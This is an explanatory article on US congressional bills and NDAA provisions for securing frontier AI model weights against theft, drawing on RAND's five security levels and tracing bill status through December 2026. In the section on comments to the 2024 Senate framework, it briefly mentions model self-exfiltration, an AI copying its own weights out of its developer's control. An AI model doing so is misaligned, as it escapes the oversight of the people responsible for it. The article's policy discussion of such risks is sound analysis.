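# Congressional bills on security standards for frontier AI model weights

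## What are model weights, and why would Congress protect them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the system without its developer. Since 2024, members of the US Congress have written a series of bills to protect the weights of the most capable models, known as frontier models, from theft. Some of the bills would have a federal agency write security advice. Others would require developers to meet federal standards or to write their own security plans for outsiders to check. By December 2026, Congress had enacted only two narrow provisions, both in the annual defense act of December 2025.

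### What a thief gets

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter description of how to combine them, called the architecture. Before training, the weights are random and the model produces gibberish. The training program shows the model some text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. The model gains its abilities through this process rather than from engineers writing them by hand. Everything it has learned is stored in the final weights, which the developer saves as files.

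Creating model weights costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, about four to every three words). At that price, GPT-4's training budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

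Someone who has copied the weights still needs the model's architecture and computers to run it on. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and RAND thinks a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. The thief doesn't get the developer's research staff, data centers, or know-how for training the next model, so the stolen copy will become outdated. Until then, the thief has most of what the developer's spending on training produced.

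The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that serves its model over the internet can log requests, block some of them and close accounts, but these controls run on its own machines and don't affect a copy running elsewhere. Nor can the developer recall or disable a stolen copy, which may already be on multiple servers abroad. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

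The size of frontier weights makes them slow to steal. They run to terabytes, and at one megabyte per second a single terabyte takes about eleven and a half days to copy out, long enough for someone to notice. RAND's stricter recommendations therefore include hardware that caps how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

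### Three things that are not weight theft

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. A rival opens accounts, sends many questions and saves the replies, without ever obtaining the weights. RAND lists distillation among the ways of attacking a model because the result mimics the original. Securing the weight files doesn't prevent distillation, so developers fight it by spotting suspicious customers. Lawmakers have also begun to treat it separately from weight security. A bipartisan bill described in Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, write guidance on it.

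Misuse through a public interface is a separate problem, in which a customer with an ordinary account gets the model to help with something harmful, such as writing malware. The developer keeps the weights and can end the customer's access.

Developers of open-weight models deliberately publish the files for anyone to download. RAND notes that securing particular copies has no value after that. Whether a developer should be free to publish a dangerous model is a serious question, but a rule against theft does not address it.

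### The case for public action

Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their models. RAND argues for involving others because the damage from a theft may extend beyond the company. If a stolen model helps somebody carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, most of the harm will fall on people outside the company, and a company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. This is a standard argument for regulation, and its strength depends on whether the models are, or soon will be, that dangerous.

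Another argument for federal involvement is that the attackers include foreign intelligence services, which have money, patience and methods that private security teams rarely encounter. RAND concluded that the strongest protection would probably require help from the national security community. This argument supports helping companies more than compelling them, because an agency can share what it knows about foreign hackers without fining them.

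RAND also gave a reason for caution about mandates. US intelligence agencies judge that several foreign services can penetrate American critical infrastructure, and RAND inferred that those sectors' existing requirements and resources do not reliably keep foreign states out. Companies could likewise comply with a rule on weights and still have their weights stolen.

### RAND's five security levels

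Much of the debate uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report, because it offered a graded answer to how much security is enough. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted possible attackers into five classes by skill and resources. It listed 38 ways of getting at weights. Many involve no hacking in the usual sense, such as bribing an employee, planting a job candidate, plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker control of a device, or even an armed break-in. The experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it was meant to stop.

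Each of the resulting levels includes everything in the levels below it:

- Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, along with better hackers who spray untargeted attacks at everyone.
- SL2 should stop most professionals who are looking for an easy opening, though it does not cover insiders.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- SL4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking groups, the kind that top nations can mount more than a hundred times a year.
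- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

SL3 calls for two independent layers of defense, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. At SL5, all copies of the weights except those that serve customers sit on a network with no outside connection, and even people allowed into the room cannot carry much data out. In mid-2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible."

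These levels are based on expert judgment. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the basics of the upper levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. RAND described the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A legislator who wanted to write "SL4" into a statute would first have to turn a contested estimate into requirements an inspector can test.

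Later work has extended the scheme but kept its five levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026 by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, adapts the levels to research know-how, which is harder to guard because a short conversation can give it away. Other work has focused on the top level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to develop a standard for it, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, has since called for a national effort to reach that level.

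### Four ways to write it into law

The levels describe protection. They leave open who should have to provide it, and the texts before Congress take four approaches.

When Congress requires an agency to issue guidance, the agency must write the advice, but companies may ignore it. For example, Section 6601 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Guidance is most useful when the agency knows something the companies do not, which may well be true of the NSA.

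The government can also set security requirements as a customer, by making them a condition of its contracts. Section 1513 of the same act has the Defense Department develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems it buys. A company can avoid these requirements by declining the business, so their force depends on how much the company wants to sell to the department.

Under an audited plan, the developer decides how it will protect its models and puts this in writing, and an outside auditor checks whether it follows the plan. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 takes this approach, with risk-management frameworks and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). However, an auditor has to pass a company that follows an undemanding plan, unless the law also says how strong the protections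 must be.

Under a mandatory standard, the government makes that decision instead and penalizes companies that don't comply. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from late 2026, would require developers to meet safety standards that the government writes.

RAND's general comments on security frameworks apply to the choice between the last two approaches. An organization can follow every instruction in a loose framework and still be insecure, while a rigid framework draws its attention to the checklist and away from its particular weaknesses. Real bills also mix the approaches. The revised FRONTIER Act, for example, contains no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block a dangerous model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

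### How a bill advances, and when it lapses

A discussion draft is bill text that its sponsors publish to collect comments. Congress cannot vote on it until a member of the House or Senate formally introduces it as a bill. The chamber then assigns the bill a number and sends it to a committee, which can amend it in a session called a markup and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

The FRONTIER Act moved quickly to introduction but more slowly afterward. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On July 23 they introduced its section on frontier developers as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* called the seven weeks between draft and bill fast for Congress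 on any subject. A month later, one of the bill's cosponsors was still pressing for a markup, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Bills that clear committee can also stall. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month.

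Both chambers must pass identical wording before a bill goes to the president. To save time, sponsors often introduce a companion bill with the same or nearly the same text in the other chamber. The House playbook bill of June 2025 (H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025)) and the Senate guidance bill of that November (S. 3202) are roughly companions and share most of a title. The House bill went to the Intelligence Committee, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, still listed it there in July 2026.

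An authorization act creates or continues government programs and sets rules for them, while separate appropriations provide the money. The NDAA is the only authorization act that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades, so members who can't get floor time for a small measure try to attach it to the NDAA. Both AI security provisions described above became law that way.

Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of the two-year Congress in which they were introduced. The current Congress, the 119th, ends at noon on January 3, 2027. After that, sponsors who want to continue must reintroduce the text under a new number and start over in committee. The Romney bill (S. 5616), introduced in December 2024, lapsed when the previous Congress ended a few weeks later. A discussion draft has no formal status to lose, so December is a sensible month to publish one. Democrats take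 over the majority in January, so most sponsors of the newest proposals will be better placed to get a hearing, though their bills will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The table lists the main texts as they stood in early December 2026. "Pending" means the bill will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes it first.

| Text | Date | Legal form | Status |
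|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Romney bill (S. 5616) | December 2024 | Mandatory standard | Lapsed January 2025 |
| House playbook bill (H.R. 3919) | June 2025 | Guidance | Pending |
| Senate guidance bill (S. 3202) | November 2025 | Guidance | Pending |
| NDAA, section 1513 | December 2025 | Contract condition | Law |
| NDAA, section 6601 | December 2025 | Guidance | Law |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | Audited plan | Pending; Trahan has since rewritten it |
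| Revised FRONTIER Act | Late 2026 | Audited plan, with a government power to block models | Pending, without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Late 2026 | Mandatory standard, through approval before release | Pending |
| SAFE AI Act | Late 2026 | Mandatory standard | Discussion draft |

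## What would the 2024 Senate proposals have required?

On April 16, 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, proposed federal oversight of frontier models in a letter to the leaders of the Senate's working group on AI. That December, they turned the proposal into the Romney bill. Both documents are mainly about the use of AI to make weapons, and only a small part of each covers weight security.

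### The April framework

The senators wanted developers to guard against four "extreme risks" in which AI would help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Senator Angus King's office published their full letter in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). The letter quotes Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had told a Senate committee that a small group working in secret could one day use AI to develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the relevant information online, but they worried more about a single tool that would gather it for people with no expertise.

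The letter came with a two-page plan, archived by AGORA as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), that would impose duties at three stages. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would have to vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers would have to notify a federal overseer before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and follow cybersecurity standards so that models "are not leaked prematurely or stolen." They would also need a license before releasing a model. Under a tiered system, they could publish a low-risk model openly but could offer a riskier one only to vetted customers or for limited public use.

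The plan mentions leaks because they would undermine its licensing scheme. A license can't restrict a model to vetted customers once someone has stolen the files, and a model leaked before its evaluation would bypass the overseer. The senators did not say who would write the security standards or how strict they should be. They suggested only that developers "could be required" to report on how they were implementing the standards.

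They also offered Congress four options for who the overseer would be. One was a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. The Commerce Department could also do the job through NIST and its Bureau of Industry and Security, or the Energy Department could, since it oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information. The last option was a new agency. KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* noted that the letter was deliberately short on specifics. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, said the senators wanted comments by May 17.

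### What the commenters wanted

Some early critics questioned the choice of overseer. In PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, Nicholas Reese of New York University said that Commerce and NIST were not set up as oversight agencies and would need new powers from Congress. He called a new agency "an extreme step" that would add a layer of approval for the military and the intelligence services. Jon Clay of the security firm Trend Micro worried that other countries would press ahead while the United States held itself back. Licensing had already drawn opposition after a 2023 Senate hearing, when Americans for Prosperity argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* that licenses would impose compliance costs on smaller competitors and help China catch up.

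Other commenters thought the plan too weak. In *Re* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, welcomed the framework as "an excellent first step" but asked for more. MIRI wanted outside auditors to check developers' security, because "AI labs should not be responsible for grading their own homework." It also wanted evaluations during training and internal use as well as before release, and security standards that covered self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a less secure place. MIRI thought that measures against theft would at first help against self-exfiltration too, but that companies should start early on specialized defenses because these take a long time to build.

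The working group that had received the letter published its own roadmap on May 15, two days before the comment period closed. The roadmap left the design of AI legislation to the Senate's committees. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, feared this would delay serious legislation until it was too late to be effective.

### From framework to bill

Romney and the other three senators, now joined by Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, 2024. The table compares the April plan with the bill.

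| | April framework | December bill |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | Adds radiological |
| Overseer | Four options | A new office in the Commerce Department |
| Before training | Developers notify the overseer | No notice of training; owners of very large data centers report them |
| Security | Standards against leaks and theft, with no named author | Standards from CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency |
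| Before release | A license, in tiers | The developer's own evaluation, then a possible government review and ban |

The sponsors softened the plan by dropping the notice before training and replacing the license with a review that the government could choose not to carry out. They strengthened the security provisions by naming an agency to write the standards and making reporting compulsory. To address Reese's first objection, the bill would have created the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, with its own legal powers and a Senate-confirmed under secretary in charge, instead of stretching NIST's powers.

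### How the security duty would have worked

The process starts in section 7, which would have had CISA "develop or identify" cybersecurity standards for frontier developers to safeguard model weights "and other sensitive information." CISA would have done this with the NSA, NIST and the head of the new office. The word "identify" means CISA could have adopted an existing standard instead of writing its own. CISA could also have drawn on the security bulletins that agencies publish jointly. The bill does not define "other sensitive information," so CISA would have had to decide whether that included training code, research results or anything else.

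Section 8(c) provided that a covered developer "shall implement" whatever standards CISA had developed or identified, with a fine for failing to do so. This binding requirement distinguishes the Romney bill from the guidance bills that followed in 2025. If CISA had identified a bulletin written as voluntary advice, frontier developers would have had to follow it.

Developers would also have had to report on what they had done, and their reports would have gone to the new office in Commerce rather than to CISA. Section 5(a)(2) directed the office to set up the reporting procedure. The office would also have had to work out how to protect the proprietary and sensitive information that companies gave it. This protection would have mattered because a file describing the defenses at every leading AI company would itself be worth stealing.

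Verification was optional. Under section 5(a)(2), the reporting procedures "may also include ways for the Office to verify such implementation," which could have meant inspections or outside audits. If the office had relied on the reports alone, companies would have been doing roughly the self-grading that MIRI had warned about.

The office would have had some staff and money for its checks. The bill would have required it to have cybersecurity experts on staff, required CISA and the NSA each to lend it at least one employee for a year or more, and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. The bill authorized $50 million for the office but nothing for CISA, which would have had the harder job of working out what counts as good security for model weights.

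The bill would have required only developers to protect model weights. Many developers keep their weights on machines that belong to a cloud company, and they would have had to use their contracts with the company to make sure its data centers met CISA's standards. Cloud companies and chip sellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report suspicious ones. This might have made it harder for a foreign thief to rent American computers to run a stolen model, but it would not have stopped the theft.

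### No deadline and no levels

The bill would have given Commerce 180 days from enactment to set up the office. Within a year, the office would have had to issue customer-identification standards, standards for red-teaming (trying to make a model do harm in order to find its flaws), an evaluation for developers to run before release, and regulations to put all of this into effect.

Section 7 set no deadline for CISA to issue the security standards, and developers would have had nothing to implement until it did. The office, however, had one year to write procedures for reporting on those standards, even though they might not yet exist. Section 8(e) let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines for the developers' duties, but not for CISA's. The bill includes no explanation for the missing deadline. The drafters may have expected CISA to move quickly by adopting an existing document, or they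 may have thought that standards against foreign spies would take longer than a year and did not want to rush CISA into writing bad ones.

The bill also has no graded security levels, although RAND had published a set of five about half a year earlier. Section 7 requires only standards that "safeguard" the weights. The bill does not say whom the standards should keep out, so they could have been designed to stop anyone from amateurs to a foreign intelligence service. CISA could have written stricter requirements for more dangerous models, but the bill would not have required it to do so, or to revise the standards later.

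It makes sense to leave such details to an agency, since Congress is poorly placed to settle the disagreements among RAND's experts. But a statute can still set the goal and the deadline and leave the engineering to others. This bill set neither, so the strength of the security duty would have depended on how demanding CISA chose to make it.

### Which models and developers the bill covered

To be covered, a model had to meet three conditions. Its developer had to have used more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. It had to be either a general-purpose model or one designed to produce outputs on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It also had to be "accessible to users in the United States."

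The senators took the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The bill's data center rule began at 10^20 operations per second, and a site running continuously at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold. In April 2024, the sponsors described the models they had in mind as "still yet to be developed."

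A threshold set at a fixed number of operations becomes easier to stay under as training becomes more efficient. MIRI cited an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. The bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress any recommended changes to the definition at least every two years. At the rate MIRI cited, by a first review two years in, a developer could have matched a threshold model with an eighth of the computing power and stayed outside the law. Changing the threshold would have required another act of Congress, whereas MIRI had asked for a regulator with the power to change it.

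The bill's definition of a developer was surprisingly broad. It included anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, meaning trains a finished model a little further for some purpose. Under a literal reading, a university lab that downloaded a large open-weight model and adjusted it would have owed the same security duties as the company that built it, even though the original weights were already public. The bill had no exemption for small developers or for those who publish their weights on purpose. The text left this problem to CISA, which would presumably have written the standards to avoid such results.

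### Would it have covered a model that never left the company?

The third condition was new in December. If "users" means customers, the bill did not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A company may use its best model this way for months before releasing it, or may never release it, and its weights are at least as attractive to a thief as those of a released model.

The bill does not define "users," but the rest of the text makes it hard to read the word as covering only people outside the developer. Section 8(d) applies to anyone "seeking to deploy" a covered model, and "deploy" means giving somebody access to the model outside the developer's custody. The government was supposed to review covered models before deployment. If a model became covered only when outsiders could use it, there would have been almost nothing to review. The definition of a covered model works much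 better if employees in the United States count as users.

A company's lawyers could have proposed a middle reading, in which the condition covers only models intended for American customers. This would preserve the review before release but exclude models the company plans to keep internal. The drafters may only have wanted to exclude foreign models that nobody in the United States can use. The broader reading seems better, but a court could have ruled either way.

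Section 7 addresses developers of covered models, but its standards protect "artificial intelligence model weights," without the word "covered." A company with one qualifying model on the American market would have been a covered developer, so CISA could have written standards for all its weights, including those of unreleased models. A company that had trained a very capable model but released nothing would have had the best chance of avoiding the standards.

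### The separate review of dangerous outputs

Most of the attention went to another part of the bill, the review before release. This review would check whether the model gave too much help to someone building a weapon, whereas the security standards would protect the model itself.

The office would design an evaluation, and the developer would run it and send in the results. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a press release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, called this a "take-home test." The office would compare the results with what a person could do without any such model. The under secretary could then open a review, finish it within 90 days, and prohibit release if the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the developer had not sufficiently reduced. A developer that lost could ask for a second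 review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill does not expressly require the developer to hold the model back during a review, though the office's regulations might have.

The press release also promised a "presumption of approval," a phrase that FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* repeated but that does not appear in the bill. The closest equivalent is that a model could go ahead unless the under secretary acted to stop it.

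Only one provision linked the two parts of the bill. It required the under secretary to ensure during a review that the developer was complying with "any other requirement of this Act," which would include CISA's standards. A review might therefore have exposed a company's poor security when it tried to release a model. But the under secretary could prohibit a release only because of the risks the model posed, and the scoring guide for the evaluation looked at safeguards against harmful outputs. An under secretary who read the bill aggressively might have argued that a dangerous, poorly secured model is itself an unreduced risk, but the bill's wording gives that argument little support.

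The separation is awkward because the review depends on the security of the weights. MIRI had pointed out that anyone who holds a model's weights can quickly and cheaply undo its safety training with a little more training. A model could therefore pass the government's evaluation because of its safeguards, and a thief could then remove them. The senators set a one-year deadline for the evaluation but none for the security standards that would have kept its results meaningful.

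### Reception and lapse

Advocates of AI regulation praised the bill. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) promised "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation," meaning mainly security against AI-assisted weapons. According to MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, did single out the provisions on cyberattacks by foreign adversaries. The sponsors' release mentioned the security standards in one line, as protection against "cyber breaches and intellectual property theft." That describes the company's loss but not the harm to others, which the sponsors raised only in connection with misuse.

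The earlier objections to the framework only partly applied to the bill. Clay's point about foreign competition was a somewhat persuasive argument against a power to ban releases, but a much weaker one against section 7, because keeping American weights out of foreign hands helps the United States stay ahead. Cost is the more practical objection to section 7, and nobody could estimate it before CISA had chosen a standard.

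The bill's supporters did not expect it to pass. The Center for AI Policy said that it had come too late for that Congress, and Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "launchpad" for the next one. Romney hoped it would be "a starting point for discussion," the same words he had used about the framework in April. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, records no other action. The bill lapsed on January 3, 2025, fifteen days after it was introduced. Romney, who had not run for reelection, left the Senate the same day.

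The Romney bill's other four sponsors stayed in the Senate but do not appear to have reintroduced it. Two later Senate bills could be mistaken for a revival. In February 2026 Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced a different 2024 bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, develop voluntary standards with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley introduced the other, S. 2938, in September 2025 (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). It more closely resembles the Romney bill because it would require developers to go through a federal program before deploying their systems. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI" (Reason, 2025). That criticism would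 also have applied to the Romney bill's review of dangerous outputs, but not to its security standards, which would have given no one the power to stop a release.

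## What would the 2025 bills have had the NSA write?

Two bipartisan bills from 2025 would have the NSA, the government's codebreaking and network-defense agency, write guidance on protecting the most advanced AI from foreign thieves. Companies could choose whether to follow it, whereas the Romney bill would have required developers to follow standards that nobody had written yet.

Representatives Darin LaHood and John Moolenaar, both Republicans, and Josh Gottheimer and Raja Krishnamoorthi, both Democrats, introduced the House playbook bill on June 11, 2025. LaHood and Gottheimer were their parties' senior members on the House Intelligence subcommittee for the NSA, as were Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi on the House select committee on China. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced the Senate guidance bill, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness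 Act of 2025*, on November 19. Both were members of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

### What prompted the bills

The House sponsors pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. A press release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), cited evidence that DeepSeek had used illegal distillation to take insights from American models. In Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*, LaHood added that China had allegedly smuggled AI chips through Singapore and called the American advantage in AI "a short lead."

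DeepSeek is an awkward example for a bill mostly about break-ins and spies, because securing the weights does not stop distillation. However, the bill counts exploiting public interfaces as theft, which would let the NSA advise on distillation too.

A report published that April by Gladstone AI, a firm with ties to the federal government, is a closer match. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Gladstone described attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000 and Chinese-made parts that could give spies a way in. The article added that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets, including model weights. Outsiders can't check that last judgment, but the cheaper attacks need no secret capabilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation cited Gladstone's findings when it endorsed the House bill in MacKenzie's *New Bill Would Create "AI Security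 Playbook"*.

In May 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which soon became CAISI, to support industry's efforts against Chinese theft, according to the House Select Committee on China. Their bill a few weeks later instead gave the lead to the AI Security Center at the NSA, which tracks foreign hackers.

### What would go into the playbook?

The House bill calls the document an "AI Security Playbook" and lists five things it must include. The NSA would begin by identifying vulnerabilities in advanced AI data centers and among the developers able to build the most dangerous systems. It would concentrate on weaknesses that are absent or milder in ordinary computer systems. This focus is sensible because developers can already buy good advice on passwords and phishing, but have fewer sources of help with, for example, an attack that reconstructs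 a model's architecture. Gladstone's report also describes this kind of attack.

The NSA would also identify what a rival would gain most from stealing. The bill mentions models and their key components, along with "core insights" into how developers train, run and engineer advanced systems. Fox News took this to mean that the NSA would develop such insights itself. A developer that tried to restrict access to everything would slow its own research, so it needs to know what most needs protection.

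Protecting the insights is the hard part because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, they generally aren't kept in a single file that a company can secure. They are spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and a visitor may learn one by glancing at a screen. An official list of the most valuable insights would also help thieves choose what to steal, which is one reason to keep parts of the playbook secret.

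The third item, strategies to "detect, prevent, and respond to" cyber threats, is a single line with no list of measures. Only the fifth item, which concerns a project that does not exist, mentions model weights by name or the vetting of employees.

### A government project to build advanced AI

The last two items go well beyond security advice. The NSA would first identify "the levels of security, if any," that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. It would then analyze what that involvement would look like and describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in "a highly secure governmental environment."

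The bill refers to levels, as RAND's scale does, but it doesn't adopt that scale or define its own levels. The words "if any" would let the NSA conclude that companies can manage alone. RAND had already suggested that they couldn't at the top of its scale, and a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, argued this more bluntly. It put most AI companies at SL2 or SL3 and estimated that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and a massive investment. Companies have little incentive to spend that much themselves, so the talk concluded that government involvement was probably necessary, while warning that such involvement had its own risks.

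Substantial involvement could take several forms. The government could inspect a company's defenses, help pay for them, or lend its own experts. The hypothetical project is the extreme case, in which development itself moves into a government facility. For that case the NSA would have to consider at least:

- cybersecurity and the protection of model weights
- insider threats, including personnel vetting and security clearances
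- controls on who can get access
- counterintelligence and measures against espionage
- contingency and emergency response plans

Some of these measures would change how AI companies work. For example, a project that required security clearances for everybody would lose some of the people who build its models, because American AI companies employ many foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a US clearance.

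The list covers only security, so the finished playbook would explain how to guard the project but not whether it was a good idea. The NSA would not have to estimate what the project would cost, how far it would slow research, who would own the models or who would decide how to use them. Who controls the models is at least as serious a concern as theft, since such a project could give whoever runs the government direct control of the most capable AI in the world. An intelligence agency is a poor choice to decide who should have that control, so perhaps the sponsors were right to leave that question out.

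The study could still be useful. If Congress ever decided that private companies could not protect a particular model, it would probably do so in a hurry, and it would be better off with a plan already written.

### The clause against regulation

The bill adds that nothing in the fourth item shall be read to "authorize or require any regulatory or enforcement action," because a study of government "oversight" might alarm companies. This is a rule of construction, which tells courts and agencies how to read a law. It blocks the argument that by asking which systems need federal oversight, Congress implicitly allowed the NSA to start overseeing them.

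That argument would have been weak anyway, since the rest of the bill gives the NSA no power over private companies. The clause is mainly a reassurance. It would not reduce agencies' powers under other laws or stop a later Congress from using the NSA's findings to justify a mandate. It also leaves out the fifth item, probably because describing a hypothetical project would not authorize anything.

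Under the bill, the NSA would write advice that nobody would have to implement, although the release from Gottheimer's office promised that the bill would protect AI systems "by implementing cybersecurity standards." The release also promised support for "potential United States secure development pathways," which appears to refer to the government project.

### How the NSA would do the work

The NSA would have to consult prominent AI developers and researchers. It would interview experts, hold roundtables, visit companies' AI development sites, and review the documents in which companies set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they promise. The stated purpose is to "assess and anticipate the capabilities" of advanced systems rather than to examine how companies protect them, though a site visit would presumably show both. The NSA could not require companies to provide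 documents or let it into their buildings, so the quality of the playbook would depend on what they chose to show it.

The NSA would also have to work with a federally funded research center that has studied how to secure AI models against state attackers. The description fits RAND, though the bill does not name it. The bill's term "playbook" also appears in the title of RAND's short version of its 2024 report, Nevo's *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*.

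The House bill exempts these consultations from the federal law on advisory committees, which normally requires open meetings and public records. Companies will speak more freely about their weaknesses in private, and discussing those weaknesses in public could help thieves. But outsiders could not see how much the companies had shaped advice about themselves.

The NSA would have to give Congress's two intelligence committees a progress report within 90 days of enactment and a final report within 270 days. The final report would have one version for people who need it, including in industry, and another for the public, and it could include a classified annex. The playbook's detailed methods and intelligence assessments could also go in a classified annex, while its unclassified part would contain "general guidelines and best practices." This would protect secrets, but companies may not see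 the most useful material because the bill has no procedure for showing them the classified parts.

### The House committee's version

The House Intelligence Committee put its own version of the House bill into section 411 of its annual intelligence bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), instead of advancing the House bill separately. According to the committee's report, seven Democratic amendments failed by 12 votes to 14 on party lines before the committee approved the whole act by unanimous consent that September. The report's summary of section 411 does not mention the government project, although the committee had kept it in the bill.

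The committee gave the NSA more time and told it to consult other agencies as it saw fit, including CAISI and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The committee also removed emergency plans from the list for the hypothetical project. The Senate bill, introduced two months later, shares several of these changes but differs from both House texts in more important ways.

| | House playbook bill, June | House committee version, September | Senate guidance bill, November |
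|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Prevent theft | Prevent theft | Prevent theft and sabotage |
| Where weights and vetting appear | In the government-project study | In the government-project study | In the advice itself |
| Government-project study | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clause against regulation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company documents to review | Any on AI security | Any on AI security | Publicly available ones |
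| Other agencies named | None | Four | The same four |
| Exemption from open-meetings law | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports due | 90 and 270 days | 180 days and one year | 180 and 365 days |

### What the Senate bill changes

The Senate bill replaces the "playbook" with "security guidance." The press release from Young's office, *Young, Kelly Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, still used the old term, as did FedScoop's headline, *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*.

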